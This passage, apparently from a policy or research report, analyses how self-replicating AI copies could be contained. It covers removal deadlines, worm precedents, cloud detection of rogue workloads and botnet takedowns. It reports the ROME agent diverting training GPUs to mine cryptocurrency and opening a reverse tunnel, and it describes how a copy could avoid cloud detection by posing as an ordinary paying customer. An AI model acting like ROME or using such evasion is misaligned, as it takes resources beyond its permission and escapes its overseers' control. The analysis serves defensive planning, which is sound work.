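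Drexler also expects defenders to have more resources. He proposes that AI teams compete to find attacks and defences before any crisis, under assumptions that favour the attackers. Well-resourced security services would then put the results into practice. His argument resembles Vermeer's point about computing power but depends much more on preparation, because he describes a world that already has highly capable security services when a dangerous agent appears. Defenders could not count on his argument if a replicator appeared before those services existed.

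Dividing the work among separate services also leaves some of the problem unsolved. A service that deletes copies still needs permission to enter the machines they are on, even if its task is short. And if the services start one another without anyone deciding to continue, together they may amount to a pursuer. Drexler leaves the conditions for avoiding such emergent agent-like behaviour to further study.

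### Would the services stay bounded?

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that arrangements like Drexler's are unstable because systems that act for themselves perform better than systems that only advise. One reason is speed. If a trading system spends half its decision time waiting for a person, making everything else instantaneous can at most double its speed. As AI improves, the person accounts for more of the delay, so competitors gain more by removing the person.

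In some hunts, waiting for approval would be the main delay. If software finds a copy in a minute and then waits six hours for approval, better software makes almost no difference. But approval is not always the slow step. An internet provider might need two days to reach the owner of a hacked television box and ten minutes to approve disconnecting it, so removing the approval would save only ten minutes. Measurements of how long each step takes in real removals would therefore be good evidence for or against Branwen's argument in this case.

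Branwen also thinks that people who check an AI's choices eventually make them worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first improved the results by choosing among the program's suggestions. Branwen says that around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas it may take days to discover that a program deleted by a hunter was a hospital's legitimate model. The chess example would apply better to containment if measurements showed that AI systems misidentify fewer copies than trained analysts do.

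Another part of the argument is that agents learn better. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop much earlier than one with a fixed number of patients, and a learning system that chooses its next example often needs fewer examples. Likewise, a search that uses each result to decide where to look next will probably find more copies than one that works through a fixed list. But most of Branwen's examples of useful agency concern choices inside a computation or a training process, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on. They are a good reason to let a hunting system choose its own queries, but much weaker evidence that it should be able to delete things on other people's machines.

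Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it ignores the risk of losing control of the agent. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or widespread failures may slow the adoption of agents. These concerns are more serious for a system that breaks into computers worldwide than for one that recommends videos.

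Two shorter pieces give more reasons to expect that tools will turn into agents. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a planning AI for the best plan, the best plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent. An official who asked such an AI how to remove the remaining copies might well be told to let it do the job. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

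These arguments give more reason to expect that someone will build a pursuer than to think that containment needs one. They are still a serious problem for Drexler's alternative. Branwen observes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers. An analyst who approves 500 removals a day and has never rejected one provides little protection, and the tool may in practice have become a pursuer without anyone deciding to build one. Defenders who rely on human approval would need to know how often their reviewers catch deliberately planted mistakes.

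### From adaptive search to standing authority

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the defence as a whole must be fast, adaptive, broad and long-lasting, and must sometimes act against an owner's wishes. They do not show that one system must do all of this. For example, an adaptive search system could find a copy at a bulletproof host and pass the evidence to the police without having any power over the host's machines.

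Showing that a hunter must search adaptively doesn't show that it needs standing authority. It might need that authority if it can't learn enough without acting, for example because it has to enter a machine to find out what is running there. It might also need it if waiting for approval would allow more harm than wrong removals would cause, and people couldn't solve this by approving a class of removals in advance. Whether either condition holds may depend on the machine. For example, a cloud company can often inspect its own systems without breaking in, and it can restore an account it suspended by mistake, but a hunter has neither advantage with a hacker's server abroad.

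Self-spreading also needs its own argument, and the best is probably that some copies cannot be reached from outside. Many home devices sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so a hunter might have to get in through an infected neighbouring device. The same problem would arise if governments followed Vermeer's suggestion of releasing AI tools first and then restricting the internet, since hunters inside a disconnected network could not use a distant data centre. But the owner or the internet provider could install a hunter there on purpose. Letting a hunter install itself makes sense only if nobody with access will install it, and it creates the problem of recalling every copy afterwards, which past attempts to release hunting programs show can be serious.

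An experiment could test these inferences more directly than the current arguments do. Researchers could release the same replicator into several identical isolated networks and give each defending team the same AI model. One team would need approval for every removal, another would follow a policy approved in advance, a third would have standing authority to act from a central computer, and a fourth could let its hunter copy itself. The researchers would count the surviving copies and the legitimate programs each team destroyed. If the first two teams contained the replicator about as well as the others, the replicator's adaptability would not be a good reason to grant standing authority. If only the fourth succeeded, the case for self-copying hunters would be much stronger.

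## How fast must copies be found and removed?

A simple model of growth and removal shows how quickly defenders would need to find and remove each copy, and so whether people would have time to approve each removal.

### The deadline for removing a copy

Suppose there are N copies. Each starts new copies at an average rate of r per day, and defenders remove each existing copy at an average rate of m per day. The number of copies then changes at the rate

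dN/dt = (r − m)N

and falls only if m is larger than r. If the copies double every T days when nobody removes them, r equals ln 2 / T, or about 0.69 / T. A removal rate of m means that a copy lasts 1/m days on average. Defenders therefore have to remove the average copy within T / 0.69, which is about 1.44 doubling times. A copy that lasts exactly that long starts one successor on average, which only replaces it.

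The deadline is about 4.3 days if copies double every three days, and about 72 minutes if they double every 50 minutes. It is measured from when the copy starts running, so it has to cover noticing the copy, recognising what it is, deciding to remove it and removing it.

If removal barely meets the deadline, the number of copies falls slowly. If the number would double every three days without removal, and copies last four days on average, it halves every 37 days. If they last two days on average, it halves every 2.6 days.

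The average lifetime also depends heavily on the copies that are hardest to find. Suppose defenders remove nine copies in ten after one day and the tenth after 40 days. The average lifetime is then 4.9 days, so a replicator population with a three-day doubling time keeps growing even though defenders remove 90% of copies after one day.

If the chance of removal is the same every day, the condition means removing half the copies within one doubling time. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant, which reports that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. At that pace, defenders could not shrink a population of copies that doubled in less than ten days, even if they removed every copy as soon as they detected it.

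The 1.44 figure is slightly too lenient when copying takes a fixed time. If each copy needs exactly 50 minutes to make another and defenders remove every copy at exactly 60 minutes, each leaves one successor and the number of copies stays level. To be safe, defenders would have to remove copies before they finish their first successor.

### Palisade's 13,000 copies

The 50-minute case is close to the most alarming published projection. Alongside its replication experiments, Palisade released an online simulator that lets users set the number of targets, network speed, outbreak length and success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, a simulation based on Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That is about 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes.

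A short calculation gives almost the same total. If each copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, as with Opus 4.6, one copy becomes about 13,000 after 16 rounds, or 12 hours. The total depends heavily on the success rate. At 33%, the best rate for a model copying itself, there would be about 96 copies after 12 hours. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% of attempts when it had to launch each next step itself. At that rate, there would be two or three copies, and defenders would have about 13 hours to remove the average copy, compared with 76 minutes at 81%.

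The lower rates seem more relevant, because every copy that Opus installs runs Qwen. The simulator also has an unlimited supply of targets, all as easy to enter as Palisade's test machines. Palisade says such assumptions make 13,000 an upper limit.

The measured times are probably too short as well. In most of Palisade's runs, the attacker and the target were isolated environments on the same physical server, so the weights never crossed a real network. The run across four countries used the internet, with a smaller model, and averaged 54 minutes per step. But each machine there attacked only the next one, which gave four copies after three steps. Doubling at each step would have given eight, but every earlier copy would have had to keep finding victims.

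The hardware requirement is another reason for doubt. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 H100s. At the cloud prices Air and colleagues give, these would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour, and whoever was paying would have a strong reason to investigate.

The Toronto worm gives a slower rate, from an actual outbreak in a laboratory. It spread from one machine to about 20 others in seven days, an average doubling time of 1.6 days. Guan and colleagues used a small network, so growth presumably slowed as the easy targets ran out, and the early doubling time was probably shorter.

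Replicators on household devices would probably be slower still. But Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Zhou and Freeman, who also consider a model that "breaches datacenters at a high pace". Defenders can't assume the first replicator they meet will be slow.

### What slows growth

A weight-based replicator must send its weights to each new machine. Sending 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 2.2 hours at 100 megabits per second. GLM-5.2's weights, at one terabyte, would take ten times as long, while a small model of 4 gigabytes would take about half a minute at the faster speed and five minutes at the slower one. These times exclude breaking into the new machine and starting the model. A copy can send its weights to two machines at once, but if its own connection is the bottleneck, each transfer takes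 twice as long.

Transfer time therefore sets a minimum doubling time for a large model, and defenders can raise that minimum by limiting how fast machines may send data. The minimum is lower if new copies download the weights from a public library, because they don't have to share one sender's connection. It is close to zero for access-based replicators, which move only a few small files.

Suitable hardware also runs out. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), a study of what it would take to contain an internet worm, used a standard model from epidemiology:

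di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, and β is the initial rate at which each infected machine finds vulnerable ones. When half of the vulnerable machines are infected, half of those a copy of the worm finds are already infected, so each copy adds new ones at half the original rate.

If a worm can reinfect cleaned machines, running out of new machines does not end the outbreak. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through messages between AI agents, models this case with 5% of infections cleared in each round of messages. If the replicator's initial growth rate, r, exceeds the removal rate, m, the infected share of machines settles at 1 − m/r. Removing copies at half the initial growth rate would therefore leave half of the machines infected indefinitely.

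Patching shrinks the pool of vulnerable machines, so a worm that picks addresses at random needs more attempts to find each victim. Patching half of the machines doubles the worm's doubling time from the start. But administrators patch slowly. Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours in July 2001, exploited a flaw that was already publicly documented. Most of its victims took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands still hadn't fixed it six weeks later.

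### Copies out of reach

In the hypothetical case of 200 copies, 20 were at a bulletproof host. Suppose again that the doubling time is five days, so defenders have to remove the average copy within 7.2 days. If they can never remove the copies at the host, the outcome depends on whether the host also accepts new ones.

The table compares two possibilities. In one, the host is full and its 20 copies can spread only to other places. In the other, a tenth of all new copies start at hosts like this one.

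| Average time to remove a copy elsewhere | Host is full: copies elsewhere settle at | Such hosts take a tenth of new copies: total eventually doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 99 | 19 days |
| 3 days | 14 | 32 days |
| 1 day | 3 | 44 days |
| Instantly | 0 | 50 days |

If the host is full, fast removal suppresses the copies very effectively but doesn't eradicate them. Removing copies outside the host within a day on average would leave about 23 in total. The defenders would have to keep removing copies indefinitely, because the 20 at the host would start nearly three new ones a day.

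If such hosts keep taking new copies, removing copies elsewhere cannot stop the growth, however quickly it happens. Even instant removal would only lengthen the doubling time from five days to 50, because copies on the unreachable hosts would still produce more copies there at a tenth of the original rate. A faster pursuer for cloud accounts and home devices would then add almost nothing. Defenders would have to act against the hosts or their connections.

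### Slammer and Internet Quarantine

The Slammer worm spread too fast for people to decide how to respond. It began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. To stop that growth, defenders would have needed to remove the average copy within about 12 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a fuller analysis by the same group, found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 machines in all.

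People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the type of message that carried the Slammer worm. This relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. The group concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic.

Slammer was so fast because its whole 376-byte program fitted in one message that needed no reply. Palisade's 119-gigabyte file is about 300 million times larger. A copy would need a 94-gigabit-per-second connection to send even 100 gigabytes in 8.5 seconds, and it would still have to load and start the model. Slammer is therefore a poor guide to the speed of replicators that must copy model weights, but a better guide to how people perform when a worm spreads faster than they can respond.

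Moore and colleagues also noted that a worm could stop searching for victims once it had infected them all. Had Slammer gone silent after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. A replicator could also go silent, and defenders who recognised copies by their attempts to spread would then lose that evidence. The removal rate in the model could therefore fall just as the outbreak appeared to be ending.

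*Internet Quarantine* examined how fast an automatic defence would have to be. It simulated a worm like Code Red, in which each infected machine tried ten random addresses per second and 360,000 machines were vulnerable. The researchers compared two defences, counting each as fully effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

One defence was a blacklist, which blocks traffic from each infected machine once someone has identified it. It worked only if the delay for each machine was under 20 minutes. The growth model predicts the same limit: at the simulated speed, an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. (The real Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, which would have allowed about 53.)

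The other defence was a content filter, which blocks all traffic that matches a known pattern in the worm's code. Defenders could take up to two hours to apply it, because a single pattern stops every copy. But Moore and colleagues assumed that the worm's code stayed the same. If every copy looks different, each needs its own pattern, and the filter is no better than a blacklist. Palisade's copies already varied, so defenders against a replicating AI should plan for the shorter deadline unless they find a signature that all copies share and can't easily change.

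Wide coverage was as important as speed. With filters at the internet's 100 best-connected networks, a worm trying 100 addresses per second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters reacted. The paper attributes this to the 0.3% of paths that the filters missed, but by its count of paths between individual machines, they missed 1.1%. Without filters, such a worm would double about every 90 seconds. With 1.1% of paths unblocked and spread evenly, it would still double about every 2.2 hours, for the same reason that a few unreachable hosts can keep a replicator growing.

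Who installed the filters also mattered. Against the slower Code Red worm, filters at the 40 best-connected networks kept infections below 5% with a two-hour reaction time. Filters at the edges of three-quarters of all customer networks let the worm reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. This is encouraging for defenders because a few dozen large companies can agree on a policy in advance much more easily than thousands of small ones.

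### When can people approve each removal?

People have to find and remove each copy in the time available and keep up with the number of cases. This table covers both, and its last column shows the removals needed to keep 1,000 copies from increasing, assuming they still have plenty of targets.

| Case | Doubling time | Deadline for the average copy | Removals per hour to hold 1,000 copies level |
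|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | 294,000 |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | 1,100 |
| Palisade's simulated replicator | About 50 minutes | 72 minutes | 830 |
| Toronto worm, averaged over a week | 1.6 days | 2.3 days | 18 |
| Replicator on household devices (assumed speed) | 3 days | 4.3 days | 10 |

If the number of copies doubles every few seconds or minutes, people can't approve each removal. If it doubles about every hour, they can just manage to approve removals for the first handful of copies, provided someone is always on duty. This soon becomes impractical as the copies multiply. At five minutes per decision, approving 830 removals an hour would take 69 people working without a break.

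If the number of copies doubles every several hours, defenders could perhaps manage with reviewers working in shifts and software that presents the evidence clearly. Moore and colleagues judged from the Code Red worm that administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours. If the average removal takes a full day, defenders can shrink a population of replicators only if it takes more than about 17 hours to double.

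If the number of copies takes several days to double, people have time to approve every removal, and finding the copies is the harder problem. NDTV reports that internet providers that quarantined infected customers cleared 92% of Mirai botnet infections in 14 days. At a constant rate, that is an average of 5.5 days to clear an infection, which would outpace copies that double every five days but not every three.

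Defenders may also be able to slow a fast replicator enough for people to keep up. If automatic filters stopped 90% of the new copies of a replicator that doubles every 50 minutes, its doubling time would rise to over eight hours and the deadline for removing each copy to 12 hours. Stopping 98% would raise the deadline to 60 hours. *Internet Quarantine* describes a cruder method, proposed by the researcher Matthew Williamson, that limits how often each machine may contact new addresses. If everyone used it, it could slow a worm up to tenfold without hindering most legitimate traffic, and it would not have to recognise the worm. It would be less effective against a replicator that chose its targets carefully and contacted few machines, although a limit on large outgoing transfers might slow such a replicator.

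Such filters can disrupt legitimate traffic. Slammer was easy to block because it used a channel that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have caused more disruption than the worm itself. A filter against transfers of model weights would similarly interfere with companies that move models every day.

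A fast automatic filter differs from an autonomous pursuer because it acts only on traffic that passes through its operators' own equipment. It may run for years and block traffic without human approval, but it does not follow a copy to the next machine, break in or delete anything there. Its operators can undo a mistake by removing a rule. A filter that wrote its own detection patterns would have more discretion, but still no access to anyone else's computer. The copies behind the filter would keep running, and defenders would still have to find and remove them, though there might be time for a person to approve each removal.

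## Can cloud providers detect rogue AI workloads?

In the hypothetical case of 200 copies, the cloud companies hosting 120 of them must work out which accounts to suspend. The closest precedent is detecting cryptojacking, the unauthorized use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Like a weight-based replicator, a cryptojacker tries to get a lot of computing power and keep it for as long as possible, preferably at someone else's expense.

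Miners make huge numbers of guesses at the solution to a mathematical puzzle. Most cryptojackers connect to a pool, a server that hands out portions of the puzzle, collects the results and shares the reward among the miners.

### How cloud companies find miners

Intruders often attract attention when they sign in. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders used stolen login details with almost full administrative rights. Amazon's monitoring flagged them because they connected from an unusual network and location and issued commands unusual for those accounts.

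Requests for capacity are another signal. The intruders checked how many machines each account was allowed to start and sent trial requests that tested their permissions without starting anything. They then created 14 groups of machines, each of which could grow automatically to 999, and some of the groups asked for GPUs. A company that normally runs a few web servers has little reason to do this. Its bill would also jump, but the requests appear in the records before the charges do.

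Miners also have to contact a pool, and cloud companies keep lists of known pool addresses. These lists miss new and private pools. But the pool keeps sending jobs and the miner keeps returning results, so software can learn to recognise the repetitive pattern of message sizes and times, even when the messages are encrypted.

A miner at full speed keeps the processor busy with the same few operations, but many miners slow down to avoid notice. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared slowed miners with ordinary server programs and found that the miners used the processor about as much or less. Their detector therefore monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, which still form recognisable patterns when a miner slows down.

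Cloud companies can also scan memory from outside. Most customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. The program that runs them, called a hypervisor, can read a virtual machine's memory and search it for the code of known mining programs. An intruder inside the virtual machine can't normally interfere with this. Part of CryptoGuard, by contrast, runs inside the machine it protects, and Park and colleagues assume the miner won't try to gain higher privileges, which would be a risky assumption about a replicating AI such as the Toronto worm.

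### Detection rates in the laboratory and on a live network

Park and colleagues tested CryptoGuard in a laboratory with 50 virtual machines and 123 samples of real mining malware. In *MineShark* (2025), Xi, Fu and colleagues tested a network detector in a laboratory and then ran it on their university's campus network for ten months.

| Test | Share of mining found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
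| Park and colleagues, laboratory, infected virtual machines | 95% | 2–4% of samples from clean machines |
| Xi and colleagues, laboratory, normal mining traffic | 94.8% | 0.3% of other traffic |
| Xi and colleagues, laboratory, mining traffic disguised with padding and with dummy and split messages | 90.5% | 0.1% of other traffic |
| Xi and colleagues, live campus network | Unknown | Alarms on up to 2.2% of traffic before filtering |

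The laboratory figures are probably optimistic. Park and colleagues trained their machine-level detector on the first 168 seconds of data from each run and tested it on the last 90 seconds, so every program in the test was also in the training data. The harmless programs were all common web servers and databases, and none ran an AI model.

The campus results show that a detector can perform much worse on real traffic than in offline tests. After one update, MineShark had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% offline, but the share of live traffic that set off an alarm rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. The update also tripled the number of mining addresses found. Two rival detectors raised alarms on more than 30% of traffic when Xi and colleagues added samples from the campus network to the test.

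MineShark was usable because it checked its own alarms. It first dismissed any address if more than 90% of the visits to it looked harmless, which removed popular services that resembled mining. This and related filtering eliminated over 99.3% of false alarms and left about 100 suspicious addresses a day. The software then contacted the most suspicious ones to see whether they responded like mining pools. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also combines a learned detector with this kind of probing, and reports an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of mining found with the share of alarms that are correct.

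MineShark found 105 pool addresses before the university's commercial security systems blocked them. The commercial systems were on average five days slower for unencrypted mining and 19 days slower for encrypted mining, and they missed 13 addresses entirely. The comparison favours MineShark because it excludes pools that the commercial systems had already blocked, which MineShark could not detect. Still, it shows that established products can take weeks to detect something that a specialised detector can find.

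### How fast miners start and how long they last

In the AWS campaign, miners were running within ten minutes of the intruders' first access. Older Google data suggest that installation can be even faster. SecureWorld (2021) reports that in 58% of mining cases the mining software was installed within 22 seconds of the break-in, and that Google considered it nearly impossible for a person to intervene at that point. The sample was small. According to AMBCrypto, Google examined 50 hacked machines, 86% of which had been used for mining.

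Intruders have also become quick to exploit new flaws. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes several cases in which they installed miners about 48 hours after a flaw in widely used web software was disclosed. It recommends automatic defences that block attacks on a new flaw before administrators can patch it.

There is less evidence on how long miners last. AWS gives no figure for its campaign. The 13 campus addresses that the commercial systems missed were active for a median of 26 days and a maximum of 98. Park and colleagues mention WatchDog, a miner that operated undetected for two years. Detection was slow or failed in these cases, so they don't show how long a typical miner survives in a cloud account. But some miners last far longer than 7.2 days, the average deadline for removing copies that double every five days.

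Removing a miner can take more than stopping a program. In the AWS campaign, the intruders turned on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so responders had to turn it off before deleting them. Forty of Park and colleagues' 123 samples used the machine's job scheduler to restart themselves. To remove an AI copy, a cloud company would likewise have to cancel the stolen login details, any scheduled restarts and any rule that automatically replaces deleted machines.

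Defenders have sometimes avoided this work by attacking miners' connection to the pool. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Akamai submitted deliberately invalid results through a criminal group's mining proxy, the server that connected its miners to the pool. The pool banned the proxy, and the mining stopped. *Akamai tool disrupts cryptominer botnets, cutting USD $38K* (Harme, 2025) reports that Akamai's takedown ended a large operation that had been active for six years. For an access-based replicator, the nearest equivalent of a pool is the model company, but a weight-based replicator has no equivalent.

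### The AI agent that mined cryptocurrency

In one case, the cryptojacker was an AI agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a group that Live Science links to the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. During training, ROME diverted some of its assigned GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks required this and it was not prompted to do so.

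The team learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations by the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times and in several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

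The agent had also opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the network to an outside computer that lets someone outside get back in. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this.

The account gives no dates, so we don't know how long the agent mined before the first alert or how long the team took to identify the cause. The alerts were automatic, but people identified the cause only after several recurrences and with access to the agent's own logs, which a cloud company investigating a customer's machine would not normally have.

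The firewall caught two kinds of behaviour that would be suspicious on almost any server. If the agent had used the GPUs to run a second copy of a model and had not accessed the internal network, the firewall might have flagged nothing, because these servers were supposed to run AI.

### Why running a model is harder to spot

Some of the signals used to detect cryptominers would work at least as well against a replicating AI in a stolen account. Unusual sign-ins would look the same. A large model would be harder than a miner to hide on a machine that is already running, because it has to keep its weights in memory even when it is doing very little, while a miner can earn something with a tenth of a processor. If the account's owner has never rented a GPU, the copy's first request for one should stand out. At the prices Air and colleagues give, the two H100s that run a copy of Qwen3.5-122B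 cost $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $3,600 to $5,800 a month, which a small company would probably notice on its bill.

The other signals don't work well for AI workloads. A running model doesn't have to contact any particular server, and it uses the processor in the same way whether it is answering a shop's customers or planning a break-in. A memory scan might find the inference server, but thousands of legitimate customers run the same software. A scan of main memory would also miss any weights held in the GPU's own memory. Probing a suspected pool has no good equivalent either, because a defender who gets an answer from an inference server learns only that the customer is running a model.

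According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies could roughly classify their customers' work without reading their data, using information they already hold for billing, and classifiers trained on technical data about customers' machines have reached 95% accuracy in recognising AI work across ten types of model. But most research on classifying cloud work aims to identify AI work in general or to separate training from inference. Training is conspicuous because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. A replicating AI only needs inference, and according to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a suitably compressed model of up to about 70 billion parameters can run on a single device, with no traffic to other chips.

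A rogue copy of an AI model would look like a small, ordinary customer. IBM's hosted models, for example, tend to use eight GPUs or fewer each, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). Even a classifier that perfectly identified language-model workloads would not distinguish the copy from other customers running language models, because whether a model is rogue depends on who controls it and what it is doing.

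*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether cloud companies could use their existing data to detect inference workloads that involve malicious hacking. It also warns that customers could add noise to their use of computing power or split their work across several accounts and companies. A self-replicating AI splits its work this way when it spreads to new accounts and companies.

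The text that a model reads and writes would be better evidence. A harness that contains instructions for copying itself to new machines is hard to mistake for an ordinary chatbot. But this text is customer data, and companies rent cloud machines partly on the understanding that the provider won't read it. A provider could limit the intrusion by reading the text only when other evidence made an account suspicious, or with a court order.

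Providers could also look for signs of replication that are visible from outside a customer's machine:

- One account sends 100 gigabytes to another, which starts an inference server a few minutes later.
- Several new accounts pay from the same source and install the same unusual software.
- An inference server runs day and night but has no outside users, because all its requests come from a program on the same machine.

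Each of these signs has innocent explanations, and a careful replicator could avoid some of the signs, for instance by downloading the weights from a public library. Comparing accounts is still promising, because Amazon's engineers discovered the mining campaign by noticing similar techniques in several customers' accounts.

False alarms would be a problem even for a good detector. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accounts running AI models, and 120 of them are running copies of a rogue AI. A detector that flags 95% of those 120 accounts and 1% of the others would flag 114 rogue accounts and about 1,000 legitimate customers. Suspending every flagged account automatically would cut off about nine legitimate customers for each rogue account. If reviewing an account takes 20 minutes, ten people could check the whole list in five working days. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would need 21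 working days, which is too slow if the number of copies doubles every five days. The 95% figure comes from detectors of cryptocurrency mining, and a detector of rogue AI would probably do worse.

### Identity checks and stolen model access

Cloud companies could make it harder for a replicator to open accounts by checking who large customers are, for example by asking for company registration documents and the names of the owners. Such checks would also leave records for investigators. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that customers could declare what they are running, and the company could then compare this with their actual use.

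A copy in a stolen account can get past these checks because the account's real owner has already passed them. Rules for large customers may also miss a replicator that rents a little computing power in many places. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above a threshold of computing power. Even before the government revoked it in 2025, the order would not have covered a copy that ran on two GPUs and never trained anything. If identity checks applied only to customers with more than eight GPUs, all 120 cloud copies could avoid them, even though together they might use 240 GPUs.

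*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that many apparently separate customers may be a single actor. The paper is about governments that might hide AI development, but the advice applies equally to a replicating AI. A cloud company that followed it would add up the computing power of accounts with shared payment details, addresses or owners before deciding whom to check. This would be much harder across several companies, because they would have to share customer records.

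An access-based replicator could avoid such checks too, because it rents no GPUs and can steal its key to a hosted model. Security specialists call the theft of model access LLMjacking, after cryptojacking. *Google report warns identity is weak link in cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers are increasingly abusing AI services. Stolen cloud logins can also give access to models, since the large cloud companies host them for customers.

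A model company is better placed to detect a replicator that uses stolen API keys than a cloud company is to detect one that runs from its own copy of the weights. The model company can see when a key is suddenly used from a new location or around the clock, and it processes every request, including the harness's instructions. The key's owner may also notice the charges on the bill. But a replicator with a supply of stolen keys can switch to another when the company cancels one.

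### What would happen to the 120 cloud copies?

Suppose 90 of the 120 copies are in stolen accounts and the other 30 are in accounts that the replicator opened and pays for. The 90 copies produce many of the signals that expose miners. A cloud company's automatic system could suspend the accounts with the clearest signals within minutes and flag the rest for staff to review. An average survival time of a day seems a reasonable assumption, although a few copies might last for weeks in large accounts that already use many GPUs.

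The 30 paying copies could last much longer. If they survive for 40 days on average, and new copies keep the same split between stolen and paid accounts, the average lifetime across both groups is 10.75 days. That exceeds the limit of 7.2 days, so the cloud population keeps growing, but it doubles about every 51 days instead of every five. This estimate ignores copies that arrive from home devices or from hosts that refuse to act on complaints. To stop the growth, defenders would have to find paying copies within about 26 days on average, which leaves time for people to trace payments, compare accounts and get a court order.

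The replicator might respond by using only paid accounts, and the deadline for finding each copy would fall back to 7.2 days. But every copy would have to earn $5 to $8 an hour or get money elsewhere, and the payments would give investigators more to trace. A replicator that depends on income would probably also grow more slowly than one that steals its computing power.

A copy is most likely to escape detection if it has a plausible identity and does nothing conspicuous. It rents two GPUs through a registered company, pays on time, downloads a public model and doesn't use its account to scan or attack other machines. Its sign-ins are normal because it opened the account itself. Cloud companies' usual abuse systems would detect almost no grounds for suspending the account until a victim of the copy's other activities complained or investigators connected it to a copy they had already found.

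An autonomous pursuer would struggle to pick out this customer, as it would with METR's hidden clusters, unless it broke into thousands of similar machines. The cloud company lacks evidence that points to the right account and, in many cases, permission to read its contents.

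## How have botnets been taken down?

In the hypothetical case of 200 copies, 60 ran on hacked home and office devices, which no cloud company can suspend. The closest precedent for removing these copies is the work of police, companies and researchers against botnets. A botnet takedown can mean cutting infected machines off from the people who control them, or removing the malicious program from each machine. Defenders have often cut off control within months, but cleaning the machines has sometimes taken years. A weight-based replicator may need no orders from anyone, in which case only cleaning the machines would help.

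### The steps of a takedown

Investigators start by finding out how infected machines get their orders. They catch a sample of the malware, for instance with a honeypot (a decoy machine set up to be attacked), and work out which servers it contacts. Some malware calculates a new list of domain names every day instead of using a fixed address, and its operators register one of those names when they want to send orders. Once researchers understand the calculation, they can produce the same lists in advance.

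Defenders then need legal authority. A warrant can let police seize a server or take over a domain name, but changing anything on a victim's computer usually requires separate permission.

A takedown has to remove a botnet's servers and domains at about the same time, because operators who lose their servers can point their remaining domains at new ones. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes a failed attempt in late 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. Authorities shut down its command servers, and the security company FireEye then registered the domains that the infected machines would try next. FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and after about two weeks the operators regained control.

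Defenders usually point captured domains at a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the connections meant for the operators. The sinkhole records each connecting machine's internet address and the time, so internet providers can identify infected customers. Counting infected machines from these records is difficult. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, explain that a German home connection typically gets a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer can appear under seven addresses in a week's log. Elsewhere, many customers share one address, so the log undercounts infected machines. A defender counting AI copies by their network addresses would have the same problem.

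Antivirus programs and Windows updates remove some malware from infected machines automatically, and internet providers can ask their customers to remove the rest. If the malware accepts a removal command, defenders who control its servers can send one. Afterwards someone has to keep the sinkhole running and watch for new servers, because the operators will regain control of any machine still infected if they reconnect to it.

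### Conficker: control blocked, machines still infected

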